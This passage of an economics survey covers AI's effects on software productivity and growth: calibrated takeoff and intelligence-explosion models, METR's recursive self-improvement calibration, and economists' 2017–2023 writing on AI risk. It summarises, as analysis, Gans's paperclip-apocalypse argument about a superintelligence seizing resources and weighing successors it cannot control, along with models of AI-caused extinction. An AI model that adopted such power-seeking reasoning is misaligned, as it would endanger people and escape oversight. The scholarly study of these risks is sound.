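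By April 2026, ten months after the announcement, the company had nearly doubled its merged pull requests per engineer. Little changed immediately after the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, but doubled only after about nine months of use. When He and colleagues controlled more strictly for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated a gain of 50 percent at the level of use they observed. Part of the delay that Brynjolfsson and his co-authors described for whole economies thus also appears within a single firm, where access to the technology was not the obstacle.

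He and his colleagues found that the added pull requests were larger and included proportionally more new features and bug fixes, even though making merged pull requests the target had given engineers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Gains were large in recent projects but barely present in old ones. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case and treat the results as an upper bound for the industry.

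A merged pull request is the result of several tasks, including planning, writing and review, so this measure covers more than typing. But it doesn't measure final output, and the study doesn't report whether the company's customers received twice as many useful features or whether the company earned more.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much more gets done. AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's pull requests by the end, but the number of merged pull requests per engineer only doubled. If people had kept a tenth of the old work and the rest had taken no time, each engineer could have produced ten times as much. The gap is even larger in earlier data from public projects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in the work of about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote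 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States and had raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6 percent, with nearly all of the gain going to experienced programmers.

The effect of AI measured in controlled experiments depends heavily on the work chosen. He and colleagues cite trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI, but also one in which experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects became 19 percent slower with early-2025 tools. Benchmark scores are an even less direct measure of output. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found no increase after model upgrades in the number of pull requests that developers merged within a week. He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three successive models, partly because the company's records did not show who used which one.

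### Who checks the code

At the company in He and colleagues' study, the additional work went to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved code without commenting.

The firm responded to this apparent human bottleneck by letting machines do part of the checking. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes. If this continues, review will be another task that machines can take over, and an elasticity estimated while people still did it would be out of date. But reversals and fixes only reveal errors that someone notices soon, not a design that makes the program harder to change in three years or a team that no longer understands its own code.

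The evidence from public projects is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged pull requests written by AI agents slightly faster on average than those written by people. But for four of the five agents studied, developers wrote more comments on the agent's pull requests than on people's. Programmers may give agents simpler and better-defined jobs, which would explain the faster merging even if reviewing had not improved.

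*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period, 17 percent of merged pull requests contained traces of AI use. In a typical quarter, the share formally reviewed by another person was about 8 percentage points lower for these pull requests than for the rest. The difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how colleagues treat AI-written code. Human comments per thousand lines fell for pull requests written with and without AI. The study interprets this as a sign that reviewers pay less attention, but the ratio would also fall if people wrote the same number of comments on longer pull requests.

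### What the AI companies report about themselves

Automation at AI companies bears most directly on the chapter's model of research, because the software written there helps produce better AI. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities.

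Anthropic's first figure covers only one task, writing code. It resembles the 90 percent at He and colleagues' company, where output doubled, and gives no reason to expect a fivefold increase in research. The 26 percent covers a wider range of work and is closer to an automated share of research tasks. But people supervised that work, so it was not fully automated, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's announcement describes what a system can do on assignments that people have defined. It does not cover choosing a promising question beforehand or recognising a misleading result afterwards.

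Outsiders can't check these numbers from public records. The 17 percent in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* is far below Anthropic's 80 percent, but it comes from public projects at many organisations and includes only AI use that leaves a trace, so both figures could be correct. Both companies also sell the tools whose usefulness they are reporting, and neither provides a comparison group.

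A measure of final output would have to relate progress in AI to the effort behind it, as Bloom and his co-authors did for computer chips. A company would report how many researchers and how much computing power it needed for each comparable improvement in its models, before and after it automated part of the work. If experiments have to wait for computing power, agents that write code in minutes will shorten the wait very little.

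## Calibrated models: how much acceleration the conditions imply

The 2017 chapter gives conditions for a growth explosion but no dates. The examples so far put infinite output 50 to 233 years away, but they used only illustrative numbers. An economist calibrates a model by choosing parameters that reproduce past data, then runs it forward to see how fast growth would change.

How much acceleration the models predict depends mostly on three numbers: the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the returns to existing knowledge (φ) and the speed at which machines take over tasks. Economists have rough estimates of the first two. They can't measure the third for machines that don't exist yet, so they have to choose an older technology that they expect AI to resemble.

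### What unlimited AI would add to today's economy

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the combustion engine and the internet did not raise that rate. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2026), Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise it, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration. He adds that harm may come sooner than the gains, because damage to a single link can have severe effects.

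Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the effect of weak links. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table gives the gain in output.

| Elasticity | Software (2% of GDP) | Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | Half of all inputs |
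|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by the journal's managing editor, reports one of the essay's illustrative results, that GDP rises by 19 percent if cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and AI replaces all of it. This matches the first row of the table, so the essay probably uses an elasticity of 0.2.

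The post concludes that the effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two, but the formula has no time variable. A gain of 19 percent spread over twenty years would add almost 0.9 percentage points a year to a growth rate of 2 percent, more than any of the inventions above added.

The formula also assumes that the replaced workers stay idle. Suppose cognitive workers, other workers and capital each earn a third of GDP, and the elasticity is 0.3. If the replaced cognitive workers did the other workers' tasks equally well, output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. Additional investment would raise it further. The table therefore shows how little one abundant input can raise output by itself, and is not a forecast.

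### Seventy years of automation, run forward

To predict how the automated share of tasks will grow, Jones and Tonetti needed data on its past growth, which no statistical office collects. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential to an industry for decades and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". For American private business, the estimated automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent over that period.

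They use these figures to estimate how much faster machines improve at a given task than people do. In the 29 March 2026 version, the gap is 3.6 percentage points a year for private business and 9.5 for the computer industry. They conclude that if the set of automated tasks had not changed since 1950, private business would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth over that period.

Their model of the future differs from the one in the 2017 chapter in two ways. Firms decide when to automate, and they automate a task as soon as a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Research uses a fixed share of output, so automating production also speeds up research. As new ideas improve machines faster than people improve, firms automate more tasks, which raises output and gives research more resources. The elasticity is 0.3, φ is −2, the population grows by 1 percent a year, and people get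 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year.

Jones and Tonetti run the model under two assumptions about machines. In the first, AI continues the historical trend in private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 income per person is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

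The second simulation starts in 2020, and from the first year its growth rate is more than twice the actual rate. The Stanford indicators described earlier showed no such break by mid-2026. If the economy does switch to this path, it will reach each stage later than simulated.

Past data are also not enough to determine long-run growth. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities: people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, their share shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines eventually do everything. All three match the history since 1950, and with the private-business numbers they remain indistinguishable for another 75 years. After that, growth respectively falls towards 0.5 percent, rises slowly towards 19 percent, or explodes.

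The strength of the feedback is Φ, which plays the same part here as γ did in the 2017 chapter. If it exceeds one, growth explodes even with a constant population. In the middle case, where people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, it is approximately

Φ ≈ (g_people + x/(1 − σ)) / g_Y

where g_people is the rate at which people improve, x is the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year and g_Y is the growth rate of total output. For private business, this gives (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about one, and the exact figure is 0.95. For computers, where x is 4 percent, Φ is about two.

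Private business is therefore very close to the boundary, and small changes in the inputs can change the predicted outcome. By the same approximation, an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3 raises Φ to 1.3, enough for an explosion. If ChatGPT's answers imply twice the true speed of automation, Φ is only 0.57 and long-run growth is 1.3 percent a year.

The March version seems to list two parameters of its automation curve in the wrong order. As printed, they imply a Φ of 1.13 for private business, so growth would explode in that case too. Swapping them gives the 0.95 and 2.06 that Jones and Tonetti report.

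The paper is marked preliminary, and its numbers have changed. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. In Jones's slides from May, growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 percent instead of just under 10. He sums up the results by saying that growth could explode, "but slowly!" The slower simulation has hardly changed, so the forecast of a small acceleration is more stable than the predicted date of the explosion.

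In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. According to the post, Jones's model now has an elasticity of 0.2, but elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The 2017 chapter's case of full automation confirms the second point. Jones and Tonetti disagree with the blogger about when this will happen. They think people may be needed for decades to rewire old buildings or look after a confused dementia patient at night. The blogger expects machines to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

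The blogger relies mainly on AI systems completing longer and longer tasks on a computer, which is weak evidence about wiring a building. But Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) also attributes most of the wider dispute to weak links. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive.

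### A tenfold disagreement without feedback

Two much-quoted estimates of AI's contribution to productivity growth over the next ten years had already appeared in 2024. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* put it at less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth* with an estimate of 0.7 points. According to Jones and Tonetti, the reply questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices.

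In this kind of task model, the productivity gain is roughly the share of the economy's costs that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on those costs. The next table uses illustrative inputs, not those of either paper.

| Share of costs affected within ten years | Average saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.75% | Under 0.1 points |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25 points |
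| 20% | 35% | 7% | 0.7 points |

Doubling both adoption and savings quadruples the result, so moderate disagreements about them are enough to explain a tenfold gap. The elasticity hardly matters, because a small saving on a small share of costs does little to make other tasks scarcer. Two economists could therefore agree about weak links and still arrive at the estimates in the first and last rows.

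Both estimates date from 2024, before companies used AI agents for much of their programming. The share of work that AI can do has changed since then, and the savings remain uncertain because the trials with programmers gave conflicting results. The calculation also leaves out research, so it would not include the gain even if AI doubled the rate of discovery.

This explains much of the difference from the faster simulation by Jones and Tonetti. Their slower simulation puts income 13 percent above trend after forty years. That amounts to an additional 0.3 percentage points of growth a year, which lies between the two estimates.

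### Models with explosive growth

The case for explosive growth usually starts from machines that can do essentially all work. In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production is enough for much faster growth, while automating research alone may not be. The result is conditional on the automation happening and does not include an estimate of when or how likely that is.

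In the 2017 chapter's fully automated economy, with a saving rate of 21 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, growth of 30 percent a year would require machines to produce 1.67 times their own value every year. If capital is worth three years of output, as in the earlier examples, it produces a third of its value each year, so machines would have to become five times as productive. If people saved half of their income, machines would have to become about twice as productive. Neither increase seems absurd for an economy in which machines build machines, but full automation would not bring explosive growth immediately.

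Tom Davidson, who proposed the 30 percent threshold in a 2021 report, considered such growth plausible this century. A 2023 review of the arguments on both sides also concluded that it was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was unwarranted. The main uncertainties were regulation, inputs such as land and energy that are hard to increase quickly, the economic value of superhuman abilities and the speed of automation. Both predate most of the evidence about AI agents, and Davidson has since helped to develop a more detailed model.

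*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of fields that help each other. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips raises the flow of new ideas by 0.5 percent in its own field and 0.6 percent in the other. Progress in either field alone would fade, because 0.5 is less than one. But when both improve by 1 percent, the flow of new ideas in each rises by 1.1 percent, more than the improvement that produced it, so growth accelerates. Higher output also funds more research, which adds a second feedback.

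In their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The six years are counted from when software research no longer needs people, not from 2026.

The contrast with Jones and Tonetti is still large, because even their faster simulation takes about forty years. They infer the speed of automation from how machines spread through industries over decades. Davidson and colleagues assume that one kind of research is already fully automated and use data on the progress of AI itself, which is much faster. In their World Commerce Review column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, they write that an intelligence explosion "has become a question of parameters". The results depend at least as much on the data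 used to set those parameters as on the equations.

Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives odds that different feedback loops would sustain accelerating progress on their own:

| Feedback loop | Estimated chance that it is enough by itself |
|---|---|
| AI writes better AI software | About 50% |
| AI designs better chips | About 65% |
| AI and robots build more chips | About 80% |

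These are judgements by researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, not statistical estimates. But the order makes sense in the 2017 framework. Better software depends entirely on finding new ideas, which may get harder. Building more chips resembles the full automation of goods, where machines can multiply without new ideas. It also requires factories and power stations, so this loop, though the most reliable, is probably the slowest.

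In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that infinite growth at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He points to the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. If the first doubling of AI capability takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. But if each new system takes at least a month to build and test, only five doublings fit into that time, a 32-fold improvement. Capability then doubles every month, or 4,096-fold a year, which is still an extraordinary acceleration but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

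### Whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration

AI speeds up research only to the extent that it does research tasks, does them well and is not held up by the remaining tasks. Benjamin Jones (2025), who wrote the 2017 chapter with two coauthors, builds a model around these conditions. In the earlier example, with an elasticity of one half and no reallocation of inputs across tasks, a tenfold improvement in half of the tasks raised output only 1.8-fold. The same improvement in nine tenths of research tasks would raise research output 5.3-fold.

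*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR and eight co-authors, tries to measure the whole loop for AI companies. The September 2026 paper calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps getting faster without any increase in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. This happens when

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1

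The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of performance. In this calibration both triple each year, so the return is one. With constant returns to research effort, this corresponds to a φ of zero, which is far more favourable to acceleration than the −2 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

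Capabilities are measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research effort, so that efficiency can double again at the same pace. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 percent.

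Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive at that time. In a more recent survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

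In a loop of this strength, each round of improvement would cause another a little over half its size, and all the rounds together would more than double the original effect. But the loop could not keep accelerating without more people or computing power.

The paper describes the fourfold gain as very likely too high. The gain also applies only to labour, which is one of several inputs into research. If salaries account for a third of research costs and the other inputs stay fixed, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59 percent, or 3 percent per point. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

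But the gain per point could have risen recently. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last 8 of the 16 points, it would have averaged 19 percent per point over those 8, above the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the loop has probably strengthened.

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, and the paper collects widely differing estimates of that rate. The next table gives the threshold for several of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

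| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Required gain in research effort per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (frontier models, first stage of training) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the authors' choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole training process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (whole training process) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the last estimate, the threshold falls below 9 percent and the conclusion reverses. This is weak evidence for a self-sustaining acceleration, because it combines the highest estimate of progress with a productivity gain that is probably too high. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold now that AI does more of the work, which would lower the return again. But the reversal shows that the negative result is not secure. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026),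 a July note on the paper, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that passes the threshold could stop soon afterwards. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing, efficiency doubles and then stops improving until the other process also gets better. Some algorithms also have obvious limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

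New algorithms may also need larger computers before they are useful. In the paper's most extreme example, capabilities equal computing power multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or computing power, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency exceeds computing power, better algorithms add nothing until someone builds more machines. This would be a serious obstacle if real research worked this way, but companies may have developed algorithms that need larger computers because they expected to have them.

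The acceleration might also stay within AI research. Code optimisation is easy to check automatically, but much valuable work is not, so AI systems could become very good at improving AI benchmarks without improving as much at other tasks in the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

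A wider economic loop could make up for a weak research loop. Better AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data that produce better AI. The calibration omits this loop for simplicity and because it is expected to be slower. The loop is already visible within AI companies, whose revenue typically triples each year, though investors still provide much of the money for new computing power.

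### Parameter values and growth paths

The table gives the version of each model described above. A dash means that the parameter does not affect the result.

| Model | Elasticity between tasks | Returns to existing knowledge | Extent or speed of automation | Most sensitive to | Implied path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, all cognitive labour replaced | 0.2 (inferred) | – | Half of all inputs, at once | Elasticity | Output 19% higher, once |
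| Acemoglu | Hardly matters | – | Limited, within ten years | Tasks affected and savings | Under 0.1 points of growth a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Hardly matters | – | Larger effect, within ten years | Tasks affected and savings | 0.7 points of growth a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | 0.3 | φ = −2 | 1.7% of remaining tasks a year at first | Speed of automation | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
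| Jones and Tonetti, computers | 0.3 | φ = −2 | 4% of remaining tasks a year at first | Speed of automation, and whether any tasks stay human | Almost 10% growth by 2040, infinite income before 2060 |
| Trammell and Korinek, all production automated | – | Not needed for the result | 100% | Whether full automation happens | Much faster growth, no date |
| Davidson and colleagues | Bottlenecks allowed | Diminishing, offset by feedback | All software research, 5% elsewhere | Speed of further automation | Singularity within six years of that point |
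| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | Not estimated | Return to research of 1 (φ = 0) | 9% more research effort per index point, against 15% needed | Effect of AI on research effort | No self-sustaining acceleration yet; no GDP forecast |

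## Texts and surveys: how open economists were to an AI takeoff

Economists now calibrate models of an AI takeoff, a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration in AI progress or in economic growth driven by AI. The Toronto papers, and the changes Aghion and his co-authors made to theirs, offer some evidence of how seriously leading economists took the idea in 2017. There is better evidence of their views on growth than on the dangers of a takeoff, which most of the economists in Toronto did not discuss.

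### Two papers out of fourteen

A singularity or superhuman machines played a part in the argument of at least two of the fourteen papers presented in Toronto: the growth paper by Aghion and colleagues and the paper on income distribution by Korinek and Stiglitz. This count is based on the papers' titles, abstracts, slides and printed chapters.

No title on NBER's programme contains "singularity" or "superintelligence". The most alarming title, David Autor's "Robocalypse Now", belongs to a paper about employment. In the conference volume, Agrawal and colleagues list both terms as keywords for the growth chapter. Korinek and Stiglitz's keywords are about inequality, unemployment and Malthusian dynamics, although the last part of their chapter is about machines more intelligent than people. A keyword search for either term would therefore miss one of the two papers.

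The other twelve papers dealt with innovation, productivity, market design, economic research itself, prediction, privacy, trade, behavioural economics, income distribution, history, competition and jobs. Some of them may have mentioned a singularity in passing, or their presenters may have done so aloud, so two papers is a minimum count. The programme allowed about 45 minutes for most papers, including discussion. The two sessions took an hour and a half out of nearly eleven hours, and both papers also covered less speculative subjects.

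Judging by Francois's recollection of the discussions, the papers probably understate how much the participants talked about such machines.

### Whom Aghion and colleagues cite

Aghion and colleagues list 52 references in their draft of 11 September 2017. Seven are about the singularity, and Nordhaus is the only economist among their authors. The others include Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about superintelligent AI. Aghion and colleagues rely on a Singularity Weblog post, "17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity", for the claim that von Neumann first suggested a singularity.

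In a footnote, the three authors cite Solomonoff and Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) for studying the mathematics of a Type II explosion. They don't discuss Yudkowsky's warnings or cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Francois cites, as do Korinek and Stiglitz. The citations show that the three had looked well outside economics for ideas about explosive growth, but not that they were interested in whether people could control the machines.

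The economic literature on the singularity was small and not well known. Aghion and colleagues did not mention Nordhaus's 2015 paper, then the most detailed economic study of the subject, in their draft of 1 September. Ten days later they recommended it in their introduction.

They also changed their definition of AI. The first draft quotes Wikipedia and a dictionary. The second replaces the Wikipedia definition with one by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This suits a discussion of superintelligence better, because a machine can surpass people at achieving goals but can at best match them by imitating them.

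### From the first draft to print

| Version | Position of the singularity section | Growth and bottlenecks in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2017 | Sixth of seven | Not mentioned |
| 11 September 2017 | Sixth of seven | Growth "is constrained" by what is essential but hard to improve |
| October 2017 | Fourth of seven | Growth "may be constrained" |
| Printed chapter, 2019 | Fourth of seven | Growth "may be constrained" |

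The first known draft by Aghion and colleagues, from two weeks before the conference, has 43 pages, about ten of them on singularities. It already includes all four routes to a growth explosion.

The section hardly grew afterwards, and the main additions to the paper were reasons why growth might not explode. By 11 September, Aghion and colleagues had added a paragraph on creative destruction and an appendix of about five pages arguing that a superintelligence could end growth. They had also added the sentence about bottlenecks to the abstract, and a reminder in the conclusion that bottlenecks matter even when machines do many of the tasks. In October the section was about a page longer.

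In October, Aghion and colleagues moved the section on singularities ahead of their discussion of firms and their data on capital shares. This made it more prominent, but they probably moved it because the singularity examples build on the models of automated production and automated research, which the section now directly follows.

The change from "is constrained" to "may be constrained" also does not necessarily mean that Aghion and colleagues had become less sure that bottlenecks would prevent an explosion. They had already written in the conclusion of the 11 September draft that growth "may be constrained" even if machines do many tasks. The new abstract matches that conclusion and fits the rest of the paper better, since growth in the four examples escapes the constraint.

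The October version includes thanks to Francois, the three organisers and the conference participants. Their comments may have prompted some of these changes, but the drafts don't show which.

### A legitimate question or a limiting case?

One reading of these texts is that leading economists considered an AI takeoff a legitimate question. Aghion and colleagues gave it nearly a quarter of their first draft and analysed it with the same equations they used for ordinary growth. In every version, one of the five questions in their introduction is "Can A.I. drive massive increases in growth rates, or even a singularity". They then ask under what conditions this could happen and whether those conditions are plausible. They also give four examples of how it could happen, which suggests they did not want only to dismiss the idea.

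The other reading is that the economists admitted a singularity only as a limiting case, the way an engineer might calculate what happens without friction. They attribute the idea to "some observers" and to "extreme versions" of the argument, and they call it a "(theoretical) possibility" in the conclusions of both September drafts. They never estimate how likely it is or when it might happen, and they recommend no preparations for it.

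Both readings fit the evidence. The drafts show that the three economists thought a growth explosion was worth analysing, but not whether any of them expected one.

On loss of control and extinction, the second reading is clearly better. In the singularity section, Aghion and colleagues model an AI that improves itself until its intelligence is infinite, but they do not ask whether it would still do what people want. They come closest in the conclusion, where they list the protection of property rights among subjects for future research on a "super-A.I."

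Their method may be part of the reason. In a standard growth model, households own the machines and the population never dies out, so the model leaves out any goals the machines might have. Others at the conference (Francois, Korinek and Stiglitz) did mention that advanced AI might turn against people, but all assumed that it would not. The three papers therefore give a better idea of what economists chose to study than of how dangerous they thought AI was.

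### Gans on the paperclip problem

Joshua Gans, one of the organisers, released a paper in November, within two months of the conference, on whether a superintelligence would take over the world. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) examines the "paperclip apocalypse", in which people give a superintelligent AI the harmless goal of making paperclips. The AI accumulates so much power that it puts all resources into paperclips, leaving nothing for anyone else.

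In *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (Digitopoly, 2017), Gans wrote that the argument had always bothered him. He knew of no serious objection to it, but thought it should be expressible in a proper economic or game-theoretic model. He believed he had found a reason for "some comfort", though he warned that the work was preliminary and nowhere near peer review.

He argues that a paperclip AI would face the control problem itself. To take over the world, it would need abilities it does not yet have, and it might have to create another AI that was better at gaining power. But it might be unable to control that AI, just as people fear they may be unable to control a superintelligence. The new AI could take the resources that the first one wanted for paperclips, so the first AI may decide not to build it.

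This deterrent is weakest for an AI with little to lose, such as one that people are about to switch off. Suppose the paperclip AI controls 60 percent of all resources. If it builds the second AI, it gets everything if that AI obeys and nothing if it disobeys. An AI that maximizes its expected number of paperclips will take the gamble only if the chance of obedience is above 60 percent. If it starts with 5 percent of resources, a chance of just over 5 percent is enough.

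Gans claimed this result only for certain ways an AI might improve itself. If the AI could increase its own power without changing its goal, there would be no second AI to fear. A superintelligence might also solve the control problem that people could not. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, published on VoxEU, he called for much more work on safety and described the greater risk as an "old-fashioned one", in which a person builds an AI whose goal is to gain power, and it succeeds.

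The argument could also be an objection to a singularity, one that Aghion and colleagues did not consider. In their fourth example, an AI improves itself whenever it can. But if each improvement meant creating a more capable successor whose loyalty was uncertain, the AI might choose to stop. This obstacle, like creative destruction, would come from incentives rather than from scarce ideas or essential human tasks.

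Economists do not seem to have taken up Gans's paper widely. NBER circulated it in February 2018, and it first appeared in a journal, *AI & Society*, in 2026. EconPapers, an online catalogue of economic research, lists three citations of the working paper, though such catalogues miss many citations, especially from other fields. Readers interested in AI risk did notice the argument. A post titled *AI and the paperclip problem* presented it on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss such risks.

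### Two years later in Toronto

Takeoff does not appear to have become a larger subject at the organisers' third conference, in September 2019. The Gradient's *The Economics of AI Today*, a participant's account, describes papers on labour demand, the market value of firms with AI skills, Uber drivers, restaurant inspections and discrimination in mortgage lending. The author mentions the singularity once, when discussing Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's 2017 suggestion that AI is a new method of invention. He thinks the singularity could be seen as an extreme case, in which AI systems that produce better ideas get better at producing such systems.

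He expects this loop to lead to "exponential growth". That means a constant growth rate, so it would not be a growth explosion in the 2017 chapter's terms.

The list of subjects he found missing is more revealing. It included AI failure, by which he meant manipulation, bias, errors and workers who ignore a system's recommendations, but not loss of control. It also included AI progress itself. Most papers treated better AI as arriving from outside the economy, and he suggested modelling how data, software, computing power and skilled people produce it. Economists need such a model before they can study whether AI speeds up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* supplied a first version seven years later.

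Safety received some attention. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, gave the dinner speech, and he and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private companies to regulate AI. Governments would set measurable goals, such as keeping accidents below an agreed level, and the companies would compete to find ways of meeting them. The participant worried about who would regulate the regulators.

### How much risk growth would justify

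*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), written six years after the Toronto conference, weighs economic growth against existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity. Jones had co-written the growth paper with two others.

A simple model illustrates the trade-off. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Society can stop at any time and keep the level of consumption it has reached. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI is then worthwhile as long as

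growth rate > yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. At the start, the right-hand side is 6 percent, which is less than 10 percent, so society should use AI. But as people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

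How soon this happens depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. The last column of the table gives the largest one-off risk of extinction that people should accept in exchange for infinite consumption, if the alternative is to stay at today's level.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Best time to stop | Chance of extinction by then | Consumption by then | Acceptable risk for infinite consumption |
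|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the one before | After 40 years | 33% | 55 times | Anything short of certainty |
| Half of the one before | After 4.5 years | 4% | 1.6 times | 14% |
| A quarter of the one before | After 2.4 years | 2% | 1.3 times | 8% |

In the first row, a society should accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the second, it should stop after less than five years. In the second and third rows, well-being has a ceiling however much people consume, so even the infinite output of a Type II singularity has limited value. Economists therefore cannot judge whether growth is worth the risk from a model that predicts only how fast output would grow.

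The calculation is more favourable to AI if AI also cures diseases. Additional years of life do not lose value the way additional consumption does, so people might reasonably accept more risk to gain them.

Jones's model adds only a yearly probability that everyone dies to standard growth theory, so economists could have studied extinction with the same tools in 2017. Jones thanks several people from the 2019 volume, including Gans, Korinek and Restrepo. He presented his work at NBER's AI conference and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which suggests that by 2023 extinction had become an acceptable subject for a central bank seminar.

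### The 2025 volume

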